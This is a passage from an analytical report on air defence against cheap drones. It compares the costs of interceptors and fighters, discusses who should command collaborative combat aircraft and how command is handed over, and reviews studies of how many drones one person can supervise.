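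Polish and Dutch aircraft shot down at least three Russian drones over Poland (Liang, 2025, *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland*). Litnarovych (*Russian Drone Swarm Exposes NATO's Air Defense Gaps After Poland Incursion*) contrasted this rate, about 16% of the 19 drones first reported, with a similar night over Ukraine when defenders destroyed 413 of 458, or 90%. The comparison is a little unfair because Poland was at peace and some of the drones ran out of fuel. Kremidas-Courtney (2025, *What Moscow learned from its drone breach of Poland*) judged that the alliance's air defence had been effective and ready.

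Shooting down the drones was expensive. The Kyiv Independent cited reports that AIM-9s had brought down three of them, and priced a Gerbera at about $10,000. Militarnyi's *Shooting Down Russian Drones in Poland Cost NATO Millions* identified the wreckage of an AMRAAM. Some missiles also missed. According to Rzeczpospolita, two landed on a farm plot and a forest plot, and one from a Dutch F-35 destroyed a house in the village of Wyryki.

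If each of the three kills took one missile, the pilots fired at least six, or two for every drone shot down. At current American prices, six missiles would cost between $3.7 million and $9.5 million, depending on the type, while thirty Gerberas would cost about $300,000. Rzeczpospolita reported that investigators leaned towards the view that Russia wanted to test Polish procedures and make NATO and Ukraine use up missiles. If so, the exchange favoured Russia on cost. Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, called fighters and Patriots an "uneconomical" answer to such drones, according to Defense One's *Poland seeks better counter-drone tech after Russian incursion* (2025).

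The cost formula should include damage on the ground, such as a destroyed house, which it now omits. Missiles that miss their targets over friendly territory still come down, and smaller weapons do less damage when they fall. This is another argument for rockets and interceptor drones.

### Ukraine's interceptors and the jet-powered Shahed

Ukraine has the most experience with cheap interceptors. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that Ukraine proved them in combat in 2025 and began using them at scale in 2026. Interceptor flights rose by nearly 55% between February and March, and by May the interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 drones of various types. If each interceptor cost $2,000 and each kill took two, those kills would have cost about $14 million, roughly the price of nine AMRAAMs.

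Russia responded with faster, jet-powered drones. It launched about 350 in June and 1,500 in July, and the share that Ukraine stopped began to fall. In September Ukraine intercepted only about 55% of 2,730 jet drones, according to *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Fenbert, 2026). A low price does not help if an interceptor cannot catch its target, and the advantage that cheap interceptors gave Ukraine over the propeller-driven Shahed lasted only a few months.

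The defence has since improved. In October Ukraine intercepted 2,688 jet-powered Shaheds and 4,455 slower attack drones and decoys, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026). *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) gives success rates of 77% against jet Shaheds and 91% against other drones for the last full week of November. By 6 December the commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, put the rates at 80% against jet Shaheds and 95% to 100% against ordinary ones.

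The number of jets getting through has fallen much less than these percentages suggest, because Russia is launching more of them. About 1,230 got through in September, and 255 in the November week, a rate of about 1,090 a month.

Fighters have filled much of the gap. Drapatyi said that F-16s shoot down 40% of the jet drones, and that air-to-air missiles for them are in short supply. Forty per cent of the 871 jet drones that Ukraine downed in that week is about 350. Shooting those down would cost $218 million with one AIM-9X each, or $14 million with one guided rocket each. Ukraine's F-16s also carry guided rockets and a cannon, so the actual cost probably lies between the two figures.

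### The war with Iran

The United States faced the same problem when its war with Iran began in February 2026. Iran sent Shahed drones against American forces and the Gulf countries hosting them, and the defenders used Patriot and other ground-launched interceptors that cost millions of dollars each, as OPB's *Cheap drones are reshaping modern warfare — and catching the U.S. off guard* (2026) reported. At $35,000 per Shahed, one PAC-3 MSE, a Patriot interceptor, costs as much as 125 drones. Fighter jets also fired million-dollar missiles at the drones, according to Small Wars Journal's *The MQ-9 Gets Cheaper Teeth* (2026).

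The defenders stopped many of the drones. Others got through, killing six American service members in Kuwait and damaging airports and hotels in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, Fox News reported. To prevent losses like these, a commander will fire whatever is available, so comparing prices during an attack is of little use. An air force has to make its defences affordable earlier, when it decides what to buy.

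The Pentagon wants to buy 3,203 PAC-3 MSE interceptors in fiscal 2027, up from 357 the year before, at a cost of $13.96 billion. This is 14 times what the Air Force requested to buy CCA, although the interceptors are also meant for ballistic and cruise missiles, against which no rocket or small drone can replace them. For cheaper threats, the Air Force has tried arming an aircraft it already owns. In May the manufacturer of the MQ-9 Reaper announced that one had shot down aerial targets with guided rockets. The Reaper is slow, so this may work against propeller drones but is unlikely to help much against jets.

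### The pilots behind a cheap interceptor

An MQ-9 is far cheaper to fly than a single-seat F-16C, but it still needs a crew on the ground, and that crew costs about 50% more. The Pentagon's hourly rates for military personnel are $182 for the Air Force's MQ-9 and $120 for the F-16C.

If each small interceptor drone needs its own pilot from launch to impact, a defender can have only as many in the air as there are trained pilots on duty. Suppose 60 drones arrive over an hour and each kill again takes two shots. A piloted interceptor occupies its pilot for ten minutes, and each F-16 flies for three hours. A self-guiding interceptor costs twice as much as a piloted one, but one person can supervise five at once. These assumptions are chosen for easy arithmetic, and anyone planning a real defence would have to replace them with test results.

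| Defence against 60 drones in an hour | Cost | People directing shots | Their time per shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-16s with AIM-9X | $76 million | 20 pilots | 10 minutes |
| F-16s with guided rockets | $4.9 million | 3 pilots | 1.5 minutes |
| Interceptor drones, one pilot each | $240,000 | 20 pilots | 10 minutes |
| Self-guiding interceptor drones, one supervisor for five | $480,000 | 4 supervisors | 2 minutes |
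| Rockets for 36 jet drones, piloted interceptors for 24 slower ones | $3.1 million | 2 fighter pilots, 8 drone pilots | under 2 minutes and 10 minutes |

The last row roughly matches the mix Russia launched in late November, when jets made up nearly 60% of the total. It assumes that the rockets work as well against jets as against slower drones, which may be optimistic.

Cheap rockets strain a fighter pilot's attention as much as automation strains a supervisor's. An F-16 with six missiles uses them up before its pilot is short of time. With 42 rockets, the pilot has a minute and a half to find each target, identify it, aim and fire, while also flying the aircraft. Better equipment has eased this somewhat. The 20th Fighter Wing says that one pilot can now make a shot that used to need two jets, which doubles the number of simultaneous engagements. An infrared seeker reduces the pilot's workload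 by letting the rocket guide itself after launch, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AGR-20 Advanced Precision Kill Weapon System II*. The pilot still has to decide whether the target is hostile.

The arrival rate matters even more than the total number of drones. If the same 60 drones all arrived within ten minutes, each of the three F-16 pilots would have 15 seconds per shot. Piloted interceptors would need 120 pilots at once, and self-guiding ones would need 24 supervisors. An attacker can choose to send drones this close together, and saturation attacks do so to overwhelm the defence.

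Pilots also have to be on duty between raids. Filling one post around the clock takes about five people, so 20 posts need 100. The White House (2026) puts average pay and allowances for enlisted personnel at more than $90,000 in fiscal 2027, so 100 pilots would cost at least $9 million a year, not counting training, health care, or the staff who run the radar and prepare the interceptor drones. With one raid of 60 drones a month, the pilots' pay adds $12,500 to the cost of each kill, three times the cost of the interceptors. With one raid a year, it adds $150,000, which makes using interceptor drones more expensive than firing a rocket from an F-16 whose pilot the air force already employs for other work.

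Ukraine's cost per kill is a poor guide for a country at peace. Ukrainian crews have targets almost every night, which spreads their pay over many kills, while Polish crews might wait years for a target.

Automation is attractive in both places, for somewhat different reasons. On the same assumptions, replacing one pilot per interceptor with one supervisor for every five cuts the staff from 100 to 20 and saves $7.2 million a year in pay, but adds $240,000 in hardware costs to each raid. The air force therefore saves money if it faces fewer than 30 raids a year. Above that number, automation costs more than it saves, but it still frees 80 trained people, whom the air force may need more than the money in a long war.

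For an air force at peace, guided rockets for its existing fighters are probably the best first purchase, along with a few interceptor crews near the most valuable sites and a stock of missiles that it does not use on cheap plywood drones. A country under nightly attack needs interceptor drones in large numbers, and will soon want them to steer themselves. A useful first step is to automate the chase and leave the choice of target to a person. This removes most of the ten minutes of steering, but the person still has to tell a Shahed from a light aircraft, so a supervisor with five interceptors needs enough time to make that judgement five times.

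## Deciding whether a pilot, a second crew member or a controller gives the orders

Unlike a supervisor of interceptor drones, who sits on the ground, a pilot who commands a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) will usually be flying a fighter at the same time, possibly under fire. An air force can instead give the job to someone else: a second crew member in the same fighter, a battle manager in a radar aircraft, or a controller on the ground. It can also pass command between them during a flight. The choice affects how much attention the CCA gets, how much of the battle its commander can see, and how easily an enemy can cut the link between commander and aircraft.

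### The pilot of a single-seat fighter

A fighter pilot is the cheapest commander, because the air force needs one in the cockpit anyway. The fighter flies fairly close to the CCA, so the two can communicate through a weak, narrow-beam signal that an enemy will find hard to detect or jam. The pilot also notices quickly when the local situation changes.

But a pilot has less attention to spare than anyone else who might command, and sees mainly what the fighter's own sensors and incoming data show. The arrangement fails when the pilot is too busy to give orders, or when the fighter leaves to refuel or is lost and the CCA suddenly needs a new commander. Lockheed Martin (2025), which builds the F-22 and F-35, says "simple and intuitive interfaces" will let single-seat pilots command drones. The company has an obvious interest in this being true, since neither fighter has a second seat.

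The best public evidence comes from early October 2026, when an F-22 pilot directed a CCA in flight for the first time. The Taiwanese journalist 曾 (2026) reports in *首次！座艙中直接下達指令 美F-22空中即時指揮YFQ-44A* that the F-22 and a YFQ-44A, the pre-production version of the FQ-44, took off from Edwards Air Force Base in California and met in the air. The pilot then sent the drone updated mission plans over a tactical data link. Stassis (2026) reports in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* that the drone's own software interpreted the orders and carried out manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks.

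The Air Force described the October orders only as "high-level" directives. They may have been similar to those given in an earlier trial. BoltFlight's *U.S. Air Force Demonstrates F-22 and MQ-20 Avenger Manned-Unmanned Teaming* reports that in that trial an F-22 directed an MQ-20, an older General Atomics drone, to follow waypoints, fly a combat air patrol and engage an airborne threat.

Reports of the October 2026 flight do not identify the cockpit interface. It may have been a tablet. 曾 says Air Force budget documents describe tablets as an interim solution. A year before that flight, an F-22 pilot used one to command an MQ-20 over Nevada, according to Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025). TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission* explained that the tablet worked through an extra computing module in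 the F-22. A tablet is quick to add to an old fighter, but the pilot has to look down at it and take a hand off the controls.

In October the pilot directed "a single YFQ-44A", according to the Air Force, quoted in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026). The combat was simulated, and the published accounts mention no jamming or handover to another commander. They also give no measure of how much of the pilot's attention the drone took up. The flight showed that the link and the software work together, which the Air Force needed to know first, but it is weak evidence that one pilot can manage several CCA in a real fight.

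In November, CCA using Shield AI's software flew in formation for the first time and practised counter-air tactics beyond visual range (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). If CCA can divide a task among themselves, the pilot could give one order to the whole group. That would demand less of the pilot's attention, although the pilot would still have to notice when an aircraft did something wrong.

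D'Urso reports that the Air Force will pair CCA only with the F-22 at first, and is considering the F-16, F-35A, F-15E and F-15EX for later. It has about 180 F-22s. If no other aircraft could command CCA by 2032, and the planned fleet of 500 were in place, there would be nearly three for every F-22, even counting those in maintenance. The Air Force will therefore need other commanders even if the F-22 works well in this role.

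### A second person in the fighter

A second crew member has the same short link to the CCA and nearly the same view of the battle as the pilot, but doesn't have to fly the aircraft. The two can talk over the intercom, which an enemy can't jam. While the pilot deals with an approaching missile, the second crew member can keep watching the CCA.

China has gone furthest with this idea. At the 2024 Zhuhai air show, it presented the J-20S, a two-seat version of its J-20 stealth fighter, as an airborne tactical command centre. According to NIDS, the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, the concept became clearer at the Beijing parade in September 2025. Artificial intelligence would help the person in the rear seat to process information and control several drones at once. TWZ reports that early assessments suggested a role in electronic warfare or as a small airborne command post, while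 more recent analysis points to drone control. These accounts describe what the aircraft is for, but they don't show how many drones a J-20S crew can command or whether it does so better than a lone pilot.

Western air forces could test this with two-seat fighters they already have. The F-15E carries a weapons officer behind the pilot, and the F-15EX has a second cockpit although one person can fly it. *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that an FQ-42 drone flew alongside an F-15E and an F-35A in 2026. But the crewed fighters did not control the drone on those flights, D'Urso notes, so the flights provide no evidence for or against a second seat. A useful trial would give the same task to an F-15E crew and to a lone pilot, then add drones until each began to make mistakes.

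Adding back-seat crew is expensive. A squadron with 24 fighters and 1.25 crews per fighter would need 30 more people to fill a second seat. If training each one cost half of RAND's $5.6 million estimate for an F-16 pilot, the total would be $84 million before salaries, or the price of three or four collaborative combat aircraft (CCA). The squadron could instead staff two ground posts around the clock with about ten people.

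The air force already pays for a second crew member in the F-15E, so using that person to command CCA costs little beyond training. Adding a second seat to a single-seat fighter for this purpose would be much harder to justify, because the second cockpit would add weight and take up space on every flight, including those without CCA.

Two people in one aircraft can also contradict each other. The pilot normally commands the fighter, but the crew still has to agree who commands the CCA. If the back-seater only passes on the pilot's orders, every order still has to wait for the pilot. Giving the back-seater command works better, as long as the pilot can still order a CCA to stop. The back-seater provides extra attention but isn't a backup if the fighter is hit, because a single hit can kill both of them.

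### Battle managers in the air and on the ground

Battle managers have the best view of the wider battle. The US Air Force's main ground unit for battle management is the Control and Reporting Center. Its radar provides the air picture, its controllers speak to aircrews over UHF and VHF radio, and data links such as Link 16 share the picture with other units, according to *The Tactical C2 Imperative* (Longstreet, 2026), a paper for the Mitchell Institute, an American airpower think tank.

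Controllers on the ground can work in shifts, and a colleague can take over some of an overloaded controller's work. They can already command CCA. Military Times (2026) reported that a YFQ-42A carried out a ground operator's commands for more than four hours. Hiring ground controllers is the cheapest way to add commanders, because the air force doesn't have to train them to fly or buy them an aircraft.

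Their main limitation is the horizon. Most tactical radio travels in nearly straight lines, so its greatest range depends on the height of both antennas:

range in kilometres ≈ 4.12 × (√height of first antenna + √height of second antenna), with heights in metres

A 20-metre ground mast can reach a CCA at 9,000 metres from about 410 kilometres away. If the CCA descends to 300 metres to chase a cruise missile, the range falls to 90 kilometres, and hills reduce it further. A satellite or an airborne relay can extend the link, but either gives the enemy another target to jam or shoot down.

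A radar aircraft avoids most of this problem. Flying at 9,000 metres, it can reach the same low-flying CCA from about 460 kilometres away, and its radar can detect low-flying missiles that the ground station misses. It carries its own battle managers, who don't have to fly it. But such an aircraft is expensive, needs a large crew and can't stay up indefinitely. Longstreet regards the American E-3 and E-2 as irreplaceable for managing a battle over a wide area, but too few and too vulnerable near a strong enemy. The newer E-7 has better sensors, but Longstreet would keep it well back because it is also vulnerable. If the radar aircraft is lost, all the CCAs controlled from it lose their commander at once.

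### CSIS's case for central command

The most direct comparison of these arrangements is CSIS's *Cockpit or Command Center?* (2024), by Benjamin Jensen and three serving American colonels. They imagined a war against a strong opponent and considered whether tactical responsiveness or operational effectiveness mattered more in each kind of mission. Tactical responsiveness is how quickly a CCA can adapt to changes around it, and operational effectiveness is how well all the forces in a campaign work towards the same objective.

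For attacks on enemy aircraft, they favoured having the pilot give the orders. In their example, two F-35s, each with four CCA, meet more enemy fighters than expected. The flight leader orders the CCA to jam and harass the enemy while the crewed aircraft pull back and consult a radar aircraft or command centre. The pilot needs ready-made missions to assign, because there is no time to write new instructions.

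For defensive counter-air, CSIS reached the opposite conclusion and preferred more centralised control, from a radar aircraft or a ground centre. One air defence commander has to coordinate fighters with Patriot batteries, warships and radars over a large area, as in the defence of Israel against Iran's attack in April 2024. Two pilots who each see part of a raid may both send CCA after the same missile while another gets through, and neither may know that a Patriot battery is about to fire.

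Central control makes CCA somewhat slower to respond. If a distant controller takes 30 seconds longer than a nearby pilot to send a CCA after a cruise missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour, the missile gets 7.5 kilometres further. A central commander may also take CCA away from a pilot who is relying on them. In another of the CSIS examples, enemy fighters threaten a valuable aircraft hundreds of miles away, and the command centre sends a flight's CCA to protect it, leaving the F-35s to carry on with their mission at greater risk. This may be the right decision for the whole force, but the pilots need to know about it before they next count on those CCA.

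The authors based these conclusions on invented scenarios and their own experience, and called for war games and exercises to test them. The argument for central command is convincing for deciding which raid each CCA should meet. It is weaker for the last few minutes of an interception, when the commander may need to react to the target turning or take a second look at it. A controller could assign each CCA to a raid, and a nearby fighter crew could then take command for the interception.

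### Command when the links fail

A central commander needs a working communications link, and China has spent decades preparing to cut American links. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Disconnected by Design* (2025) proposes that fighter pilots plan to fight without them. Headquarters would broadcast objectives and intelligence, and pilots would listen without replying so that the enemy could not locate them from their transmissions. Each F-22 or F-35 would act as an airborne command post and direct its CCA over low-power or optical links.

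This would keep CCA under human command after headquarters had lost contact, which is a strong argument for training pilots to command them. It would also be demanding for those pilots, who would have to build their own picture of the battle and direct other aircraft while flying their own. The article acknowledges that its concept needs more advanced fighters, defended forward bases and a shift towards training for decentralised operations.

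One-way orders suit attacks deep in enemy airspace better than air defence. Headquarters can't tell which pilots received a broadcast, or whether two of them are about to intercept the same drone. A defender over its own territory also has options an attacker lacks, such as buried cables between ground stations, and the enemy's jammers may be farther away. One-way orders would therefore be a poor first choice for the defender, but a reasonable backup if the network fails.

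Longstreet, a serving Air Force officer, also expects fixed ground centres to fail early in a war with China. They can't move, their radars transmit continuously, and the convoys that supply them reveal which sites matter. Fighters protecting them can't fly other missions. But Longstreet would keep the controllers and make the network around them mobile, with communications relays on refuelling tankers, cheap uncrewed aircraft that carry sensors and radios, and ground sensors that move often.

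The relays have worked well in easier conditions. With only two to four aircraft, the US Air Force kept one in the air around the clock, and a single flight over Afghanistan could connect dozens of users. But China, unlike the Taliban, can jam satellites and threaten aircraft at the height where the relays fly. Longstreet therefore proposes using several links in a fixed order, starting with one satellite network, then a second, and finally direct radio between aircraft. A tanker is already a target, so Longstreet thinks carrying a relay would add little to its danger.

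The mobile network would not reduce staffing much. Longstreet reports that command sites with few or no staff have repeatedly disappointed, because equipment breaks, software needs updating and knowledge is lost when people leave. Tankers and small drones can carry the signal, but someone still has to make the decisions. An air force that wants central control in wartime has to pay for controllers and several ways to reach the aircraft, and it needs pilots who can take over if all those links fail.

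### Passing command without a gap

Any of these arrangements will involve handovers, such as when a fighter runs low on fuel, a CCA crosses into another sector, or a pilot becomes too busy. Longstreet wants control to pass to whichever ground post, tanker or other aircraft is best placed to survive and decide quickly. CSIS suggests that soldiers who direct air strikes from the ground might also take control of CCA, so command could pass from one service to another.

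Even a handover between two consoles in the same room can go wrong. In April 2006, an American Predator B border-patrol drone crashed near Nogales, Arizona, after its pilot switched control from one console to the one beside it. A lever on the second console was set to cut off the fuel. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the pilot had not followed the checklist for changing consoles. Collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) need less direct control, but a new commander could make a similar mistake by taking over an aircraft without knowing that it already has permission to fire.

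In a safe handover, the current commander would offer control to the next one and tell them what the CCA is doing, how much fuel and how many weapons it has, what it is tracking and what it may attack. The next commander would check that their own link works and accept by name. The CCA's software would then switch to the new commander and confirm this to both people. Until the switch, the first commander would remain responsible, even if the offer went unanswered.

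A collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) should accept tasks from only one person at a time. It can do this by numbering each period of command. If the fighter pilot holds period seven and a ground controller takes over for period eight, the CCA rejects any later order marked seven, even if the pilot missed the confirmation and still believes they are in charge. The CCA should still accept orders to stop from either person. An unnecessary stop may waste a missile or let a target go, but that is less serious than attacking the wrong aircraft, which may happen if both people can order an attack.

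Handover is harder after the current commander has lost contact, because nobody can ask them to give up command. One solution is for command to expire unless the commander renews it. If it lasts ten seconds, a successor can take over after ten seconds of silence without the risk of two people holding command. A cruise missile flies 2.5 kilometres in that time, compared with 15 kilometres in a minute, but a shorter limit makes the fighter transmit more often, which helps an enemy find it. Until someone takes over, the CCA has to follow its lost-link instructions.

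Different services also need compatible radios and encryption keys, and the same rules for using weapons. An Army controller whose rules are looser than the Air Force's should not be able to widen a CCA's permissions just by taking it over. Longstreet warns that automated handovers need legal agreements and policy waivers in place before a crisis. The agreements should name the posts that may take command and their order of succession, and should normally forbid a handover from the time permission to fire is given until the attack ends.

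### Matching the commander to the task

For most air defence, a controller on the ground or in a radar aircraft should assign the CCA to a raid, and the nearest suitable fighter crew should take command when the interception needs close attention. A lone pilot should command fewer CCA than a two-person crew. The table applies this to six common tasks and is a starting point for trials, since the public evidence consists mostly of scenarios and a few short flights.

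| Defensive task | First choice of commander | Who takes over | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine patrol near home bases | Ground controller | Pilot of a fighter on alert | Cheapest to staff around the clock, with short links |
| Identifying an unknown aircraft among airliners | Crew of the nearest fighter | Ground controller | Someone may need to look at it from close by |
| Large raid by drones and missiles | Ground centre, with a radar aircraft if available | Fighter crews, each in an assigned sector | One plan has to cover aircraft and ground-based missiles |
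| Chasing low-flying cruise missiles | Battle manager in a radar aircraft | Crew of the nearest fighter | Ground radio and radar may not reach below the horizon |
| Protecting a tanker or radar aircraft | Battle manager in a radar aircraft | Leader of the fighter escort | The battle manager sees threats early, and the escort can continue if the radar aircraft is lost |
| Forward patrol under heavy jamming | Second crew member in a two-seat fighter, or a lone pilot with fewer CCA | Crew of another fighter in the patrol | Short links are the most likely to keep working |

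## Working out how many aircraft one person can command

Once an air force has chosen who will command its CCA, it has to decide how many to give each person. Engineers use the term fan-out for the number of vehicles one person can direct before performance drops. No single figure fits every job. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) reports that people directed anywhere from one to 12 drones in earlier simulations. But most estimates rely on the same simple calculation, which a planner can use to see which assumptions matter.

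### The fan-out formula

The idea comes from robotics. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood reasoned that a person can direct more robots if each one works alone for longer and takes less of the person's time when it needs attention.

Suppose a CCA can carry on alone for 60 seconds before its performance falls below an acceptable level. This is its neglect time, or NT. The commander then needs 20 seconds to understand the situation, decide what to do and give a new order. This is the interaction time, or IT. While the first CCA runs alone for 60 seconds, the commander can attend to three others for 20 seconds each, and gets back to the first just as it needs help. One person can therefore direct four:

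fan-out = NT ÷ IT + 1 = 60 ÷ 20 + 1 = 4

Calculating by share of attention gives the same result. Each collaborative combat aircraft takes up 20 seconds in every 80, or 25% of the commander's time, so four take up all of it. A fighter pilot who needs half their attention for flying can direct two.

These best cases hold only if the CCA need help one after another at regular intervals and the commander never pauses, forgets an aircraft or looks at the wrong one.

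### Waiting, and how busy a person can be

Cummings and Mitchell made the formula more realistic by adding waiting time, or WT. A drone may have to wait because its commander is busy with another one, or because the commander hasn't noticed that it needs anything:

fan-out = NT ÷ (IT + WT) + 1

If each CCA waits an average of ten seconds, fan-out falls from four to three. If it waits 20 seconds, fan-out falls to 2.5, which in practice means two aircraft.

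Cummings and Mitchell measured how long drones really wait by having 12 people, mostly military officers or trainees, each supervise four simulated drones that were attacking air defences. Each person did an easier and a harder 30-minute session, using one of four versions of the software with different amounts of automation. Failing to notice a problem caused 63% of the waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. When Cummings and Mitchell included the waits in the formula, its predictions for the harder session dropped by 36% to 67%. A cut of that size would reduce the four CCA in the example to between 1.3 and 2.6.

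The smallest drop came with the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Only three people used each version, and the simulation ran several times faster than real time, so the percentages are rough. The main cause of the delay is still a serious concern for air defence, because faster controls don't help a pilot who has not noticed that a CCA is in trouble.

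Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators' performance fell sharply once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Within that limit, a full-time controller on the ground could direct 2.8 CCAs, or two in practice, if each took 25% of the controller's time. A fighter pilot who spends 50% of the time flying would have only 20% left, which is less than a single CCA needs. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because experienced pilots fly partly by habit and can do some other work at the same time.

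Average workload also understates the demand on a pilot at the busiest moments. In a raid, every CCA may need a decision at once because all are responding to the same attackers. If four CCA each find a target at the same time and each decision takes 20 seconds, the last one waits a minute, during which a cruise missile covers 15 kilometres. A pilot who can give these decisions only half their attention might need 40 seconds for each. The last CCA would then wait two minutes, and the missile would cover 30 kilometres.

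*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) found that the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots people could manage. It distinguishes a robot's actual neglect time, which is how long it can work alone, from the neglect time its operator expects. If a CCA can work alone for 60 seconds but the pilot doesn't trust it and checks after 30, fan-out falls from four to 2.5. A pilot who expects it to manage 90 seconds leaves it in difficulty for 30 seconds each time. Better software therefore raises fan-out only if pilots learn how far to rely on it.

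### Ordering an outcome instead of a route

The most promising way to let one person command more aircraft is task-based guidance. The commander orders an outcome, such as "search the northern sector", and leaves the details to each CCA's software. With route-based guidance, the commander would have to specify every turn and change of altitude.

Task-based guidance mainly increases neglect time. A heading might take five seconds to send and keep the CCA usefully occupied for 15, which gives a fan-out of four. An order to search a sector might take 20 seconds, because the pilot has to think about boundaries and limits, but it could keep the CCA usefully occupied for five minutes, which would give a fan-out of 16.

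Now suppose the search finds an unidentified aircraft. The CCA can follow it for 60 seconds before the pilot has to make a decision, and the pilot takes 40 seconds to examine the evidence. Fan-out drops from 16 to 2.5, although the pilot and the CCA are the same. Task-based guidance spares the pilot most of the work of flying the CCA but little of the work of judging what it has found. An air force that measures fan-out on a quiet patrol will therefore get a figure that is far too high for a raid.

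Commanders can save more time by giving one order to a whole group. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025) reports three experiments showing that people need group orders to direct large numbers of robots, but become less able to observe and direct each one. For air defence, this trade-off is reasonable while a group is searching or moving into position, but poor when a single CCA is about to fire.

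### What pilots managed in simulators

The simplest way to find out whether supervising drones distracts a pilot is to see whether the pilot flies worse while doing it. In *Effects of UAV Supervisory Control on F-18 Formation Flight Performance*, McMullen and Grass (2013) asked 34 military fighter aviators to fly an F-18 simulator in close formation for three five-minute sessions. In one session they only flew. In another they also used a targeting camera, a normal job for a fighter crew. In the third they supervised drones on a tablet mounted beside the cockpit canopy, sending them to look at suspicious sites, judging whether the pictures showed a threat, and ordering attacks.

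Both extra jobs made the aviators fall further behind the lead aircraft and hold their position less steadily. Supervising drones was significantly harder than using the camera, and McMullen and Grass found no evidence that aviators with more flying hours coped better with it. The effect would probably be smaller on a normal patrol, because close formation needs almost constant attention. But the participants were suitable, they were flying, and there were more of them than in most such experiments. The result gives good reason to doubt that an air force can solve the problem just by choosing its most experienced pilots.

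In *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness*, Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025) studied whether pilots keep track of where their drones are. Five military helicopter pilots, with an average of 2,265 flying hours, sat in an attack helicopter simulator but did not have to fly it. They used a touchscreen map to assign tasks to drones, starting with one drone and working up to seven. They occasionally received a message to look at a particular drone, and cameras recorded how long their eyes took to find it.

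| Drones | Responses | Median time | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 0.48 seconds | 0.74 seconds |
| 3 | 7 | 0.80 seconds | 0.83 seconds |
| 4 | 6 | 0.54 seconds | 0.68 seconds |
| 6 | 16 | 0.75 seconds | 1.00 seconds |
| 7 | 14 | 0.67 seconds | 0.96 seconds |

The data from Shillig and colleagues don't support their conclusion that pilots seemed to lose awareness with more than two drones, and that pilots could track far fewer than the five to seven the researchers had expected. None of the differences between numbers of drones was statistically significant. Even the clearest difference, between two drones and three, would arise by chance alone about one time in six. With four drones, the median was almost back to its level with two. The pilots also received more drones as the session went on, so practice and tiredness changed along with the number of drones.

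The researchers blamed a few very slow responses with two drones on poor preliminary training, and argued that the change from two to three would be significant if those responses were excluded. But dropping slow responses from only one group after seeing the results will make that group look faster. The experiment doesn't show that pilots can track seven drones either, because 59 responses from five people are too few to rule out a real decline.

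Even if the decline is real, a third of a second matters little when a decision takes 20 seconds. The more interesting finding is that pilots who lost track of a drone often looked first at a different one, usually one they had dealt with recently. In combat, a pilot who confuses two CCA might give an order to the wrong one.

### Three drones in a simulated dogfight

The experiment closest to the CCA mission is Autonomy for Air Combat Missions (ATACM), which an American military laboratory ran with nine former military pilots. Each flew a simulated fighter and commanded three drones against four enemy aircraft. They had ten minutes to destroy all four before a friendly bomber arrived and became vulnerable. The orders they gave the drones ranged from "turn left" to "attack target".

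Andrews, Rusnock and colleagues (2020), in *Reshaping Airpower*, used video of these flights to build a computer model of the pilot, then ran it 1,000 times each with and without the drones. An average of 1.58 enemy aircraft survived with the drones, compared with 3.78 when the fighter was alone. The drones raised the pilot's average workload by a quarter, from 33.8 to 42.3, on a scale where 60 marks overload. Workload briefly passed 60 when radio messages arrived during an attack.

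These results are encouraging, but a fighter with three drones was always likely to do better against four opponents than a fighter alone. A fairer comparison would have given the lone pilot three crewed wingmen. The team also destroyed all four enemy aircraft in only 18% of the runs, so a pilot can have a manageable workload and still fail to protect the bomber.

The model also helps show where task-based guidance saves effort. Andrews and colleagues gave a basic steering order a workload score of 7.3 and the most automated kind of order 6.6, so most of the saving must come from giving fewer orders rather than easier ones. The pilot still has to do the harder work of checking what the drones are doing, and deciding whether to overrule one scored 11.2.

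*Human Performance Modeling* (Andrews, 2020), the thesis behind the model, concluded that a pilot could successfully command up to three drones with a mixture of detailed and high-level orders. The original experiment used three drones, so this is better evidence that three is possible than that four is too many. But the workload figures are predictions, and the model left out the strain of hard manoeuvres and some of the pilot's routine checks of instruments and airspace. Andrews and colleagues thought including these would probably have raised the workload. Radio traffic would also be heavier in a large air defence battle, where the pilot has to coordinate with radar crews and missile batteries.

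### One person and a hundred robots

The largest number by far comes from trials that the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held in mock towns on army bases. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) concluded in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can. At Fort Campbell in November 2021, a commander in a virtual-reality headset sent ground robots and small drones to search buildings, find hostile targets and disable them. On one shift the swarm had 91 real vehicles, later joined by 30 simulated ones, and the commander deployed 103 of them after the first 35 minutes.

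The team estimated the commander's workload every five seconds, mainly from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise. Of 12,181 estimates, only 377 (about 3%) were above the threshold for overload, but they occurred in eight of the 12 shifts and tended to cluster. While important visitors were watching the start of one shift, the commander was overloaded 16% of the time. Later in that shift, the commander was overloaded for more than three and a half minutes while working out which robots were still active and which needed new batteries.

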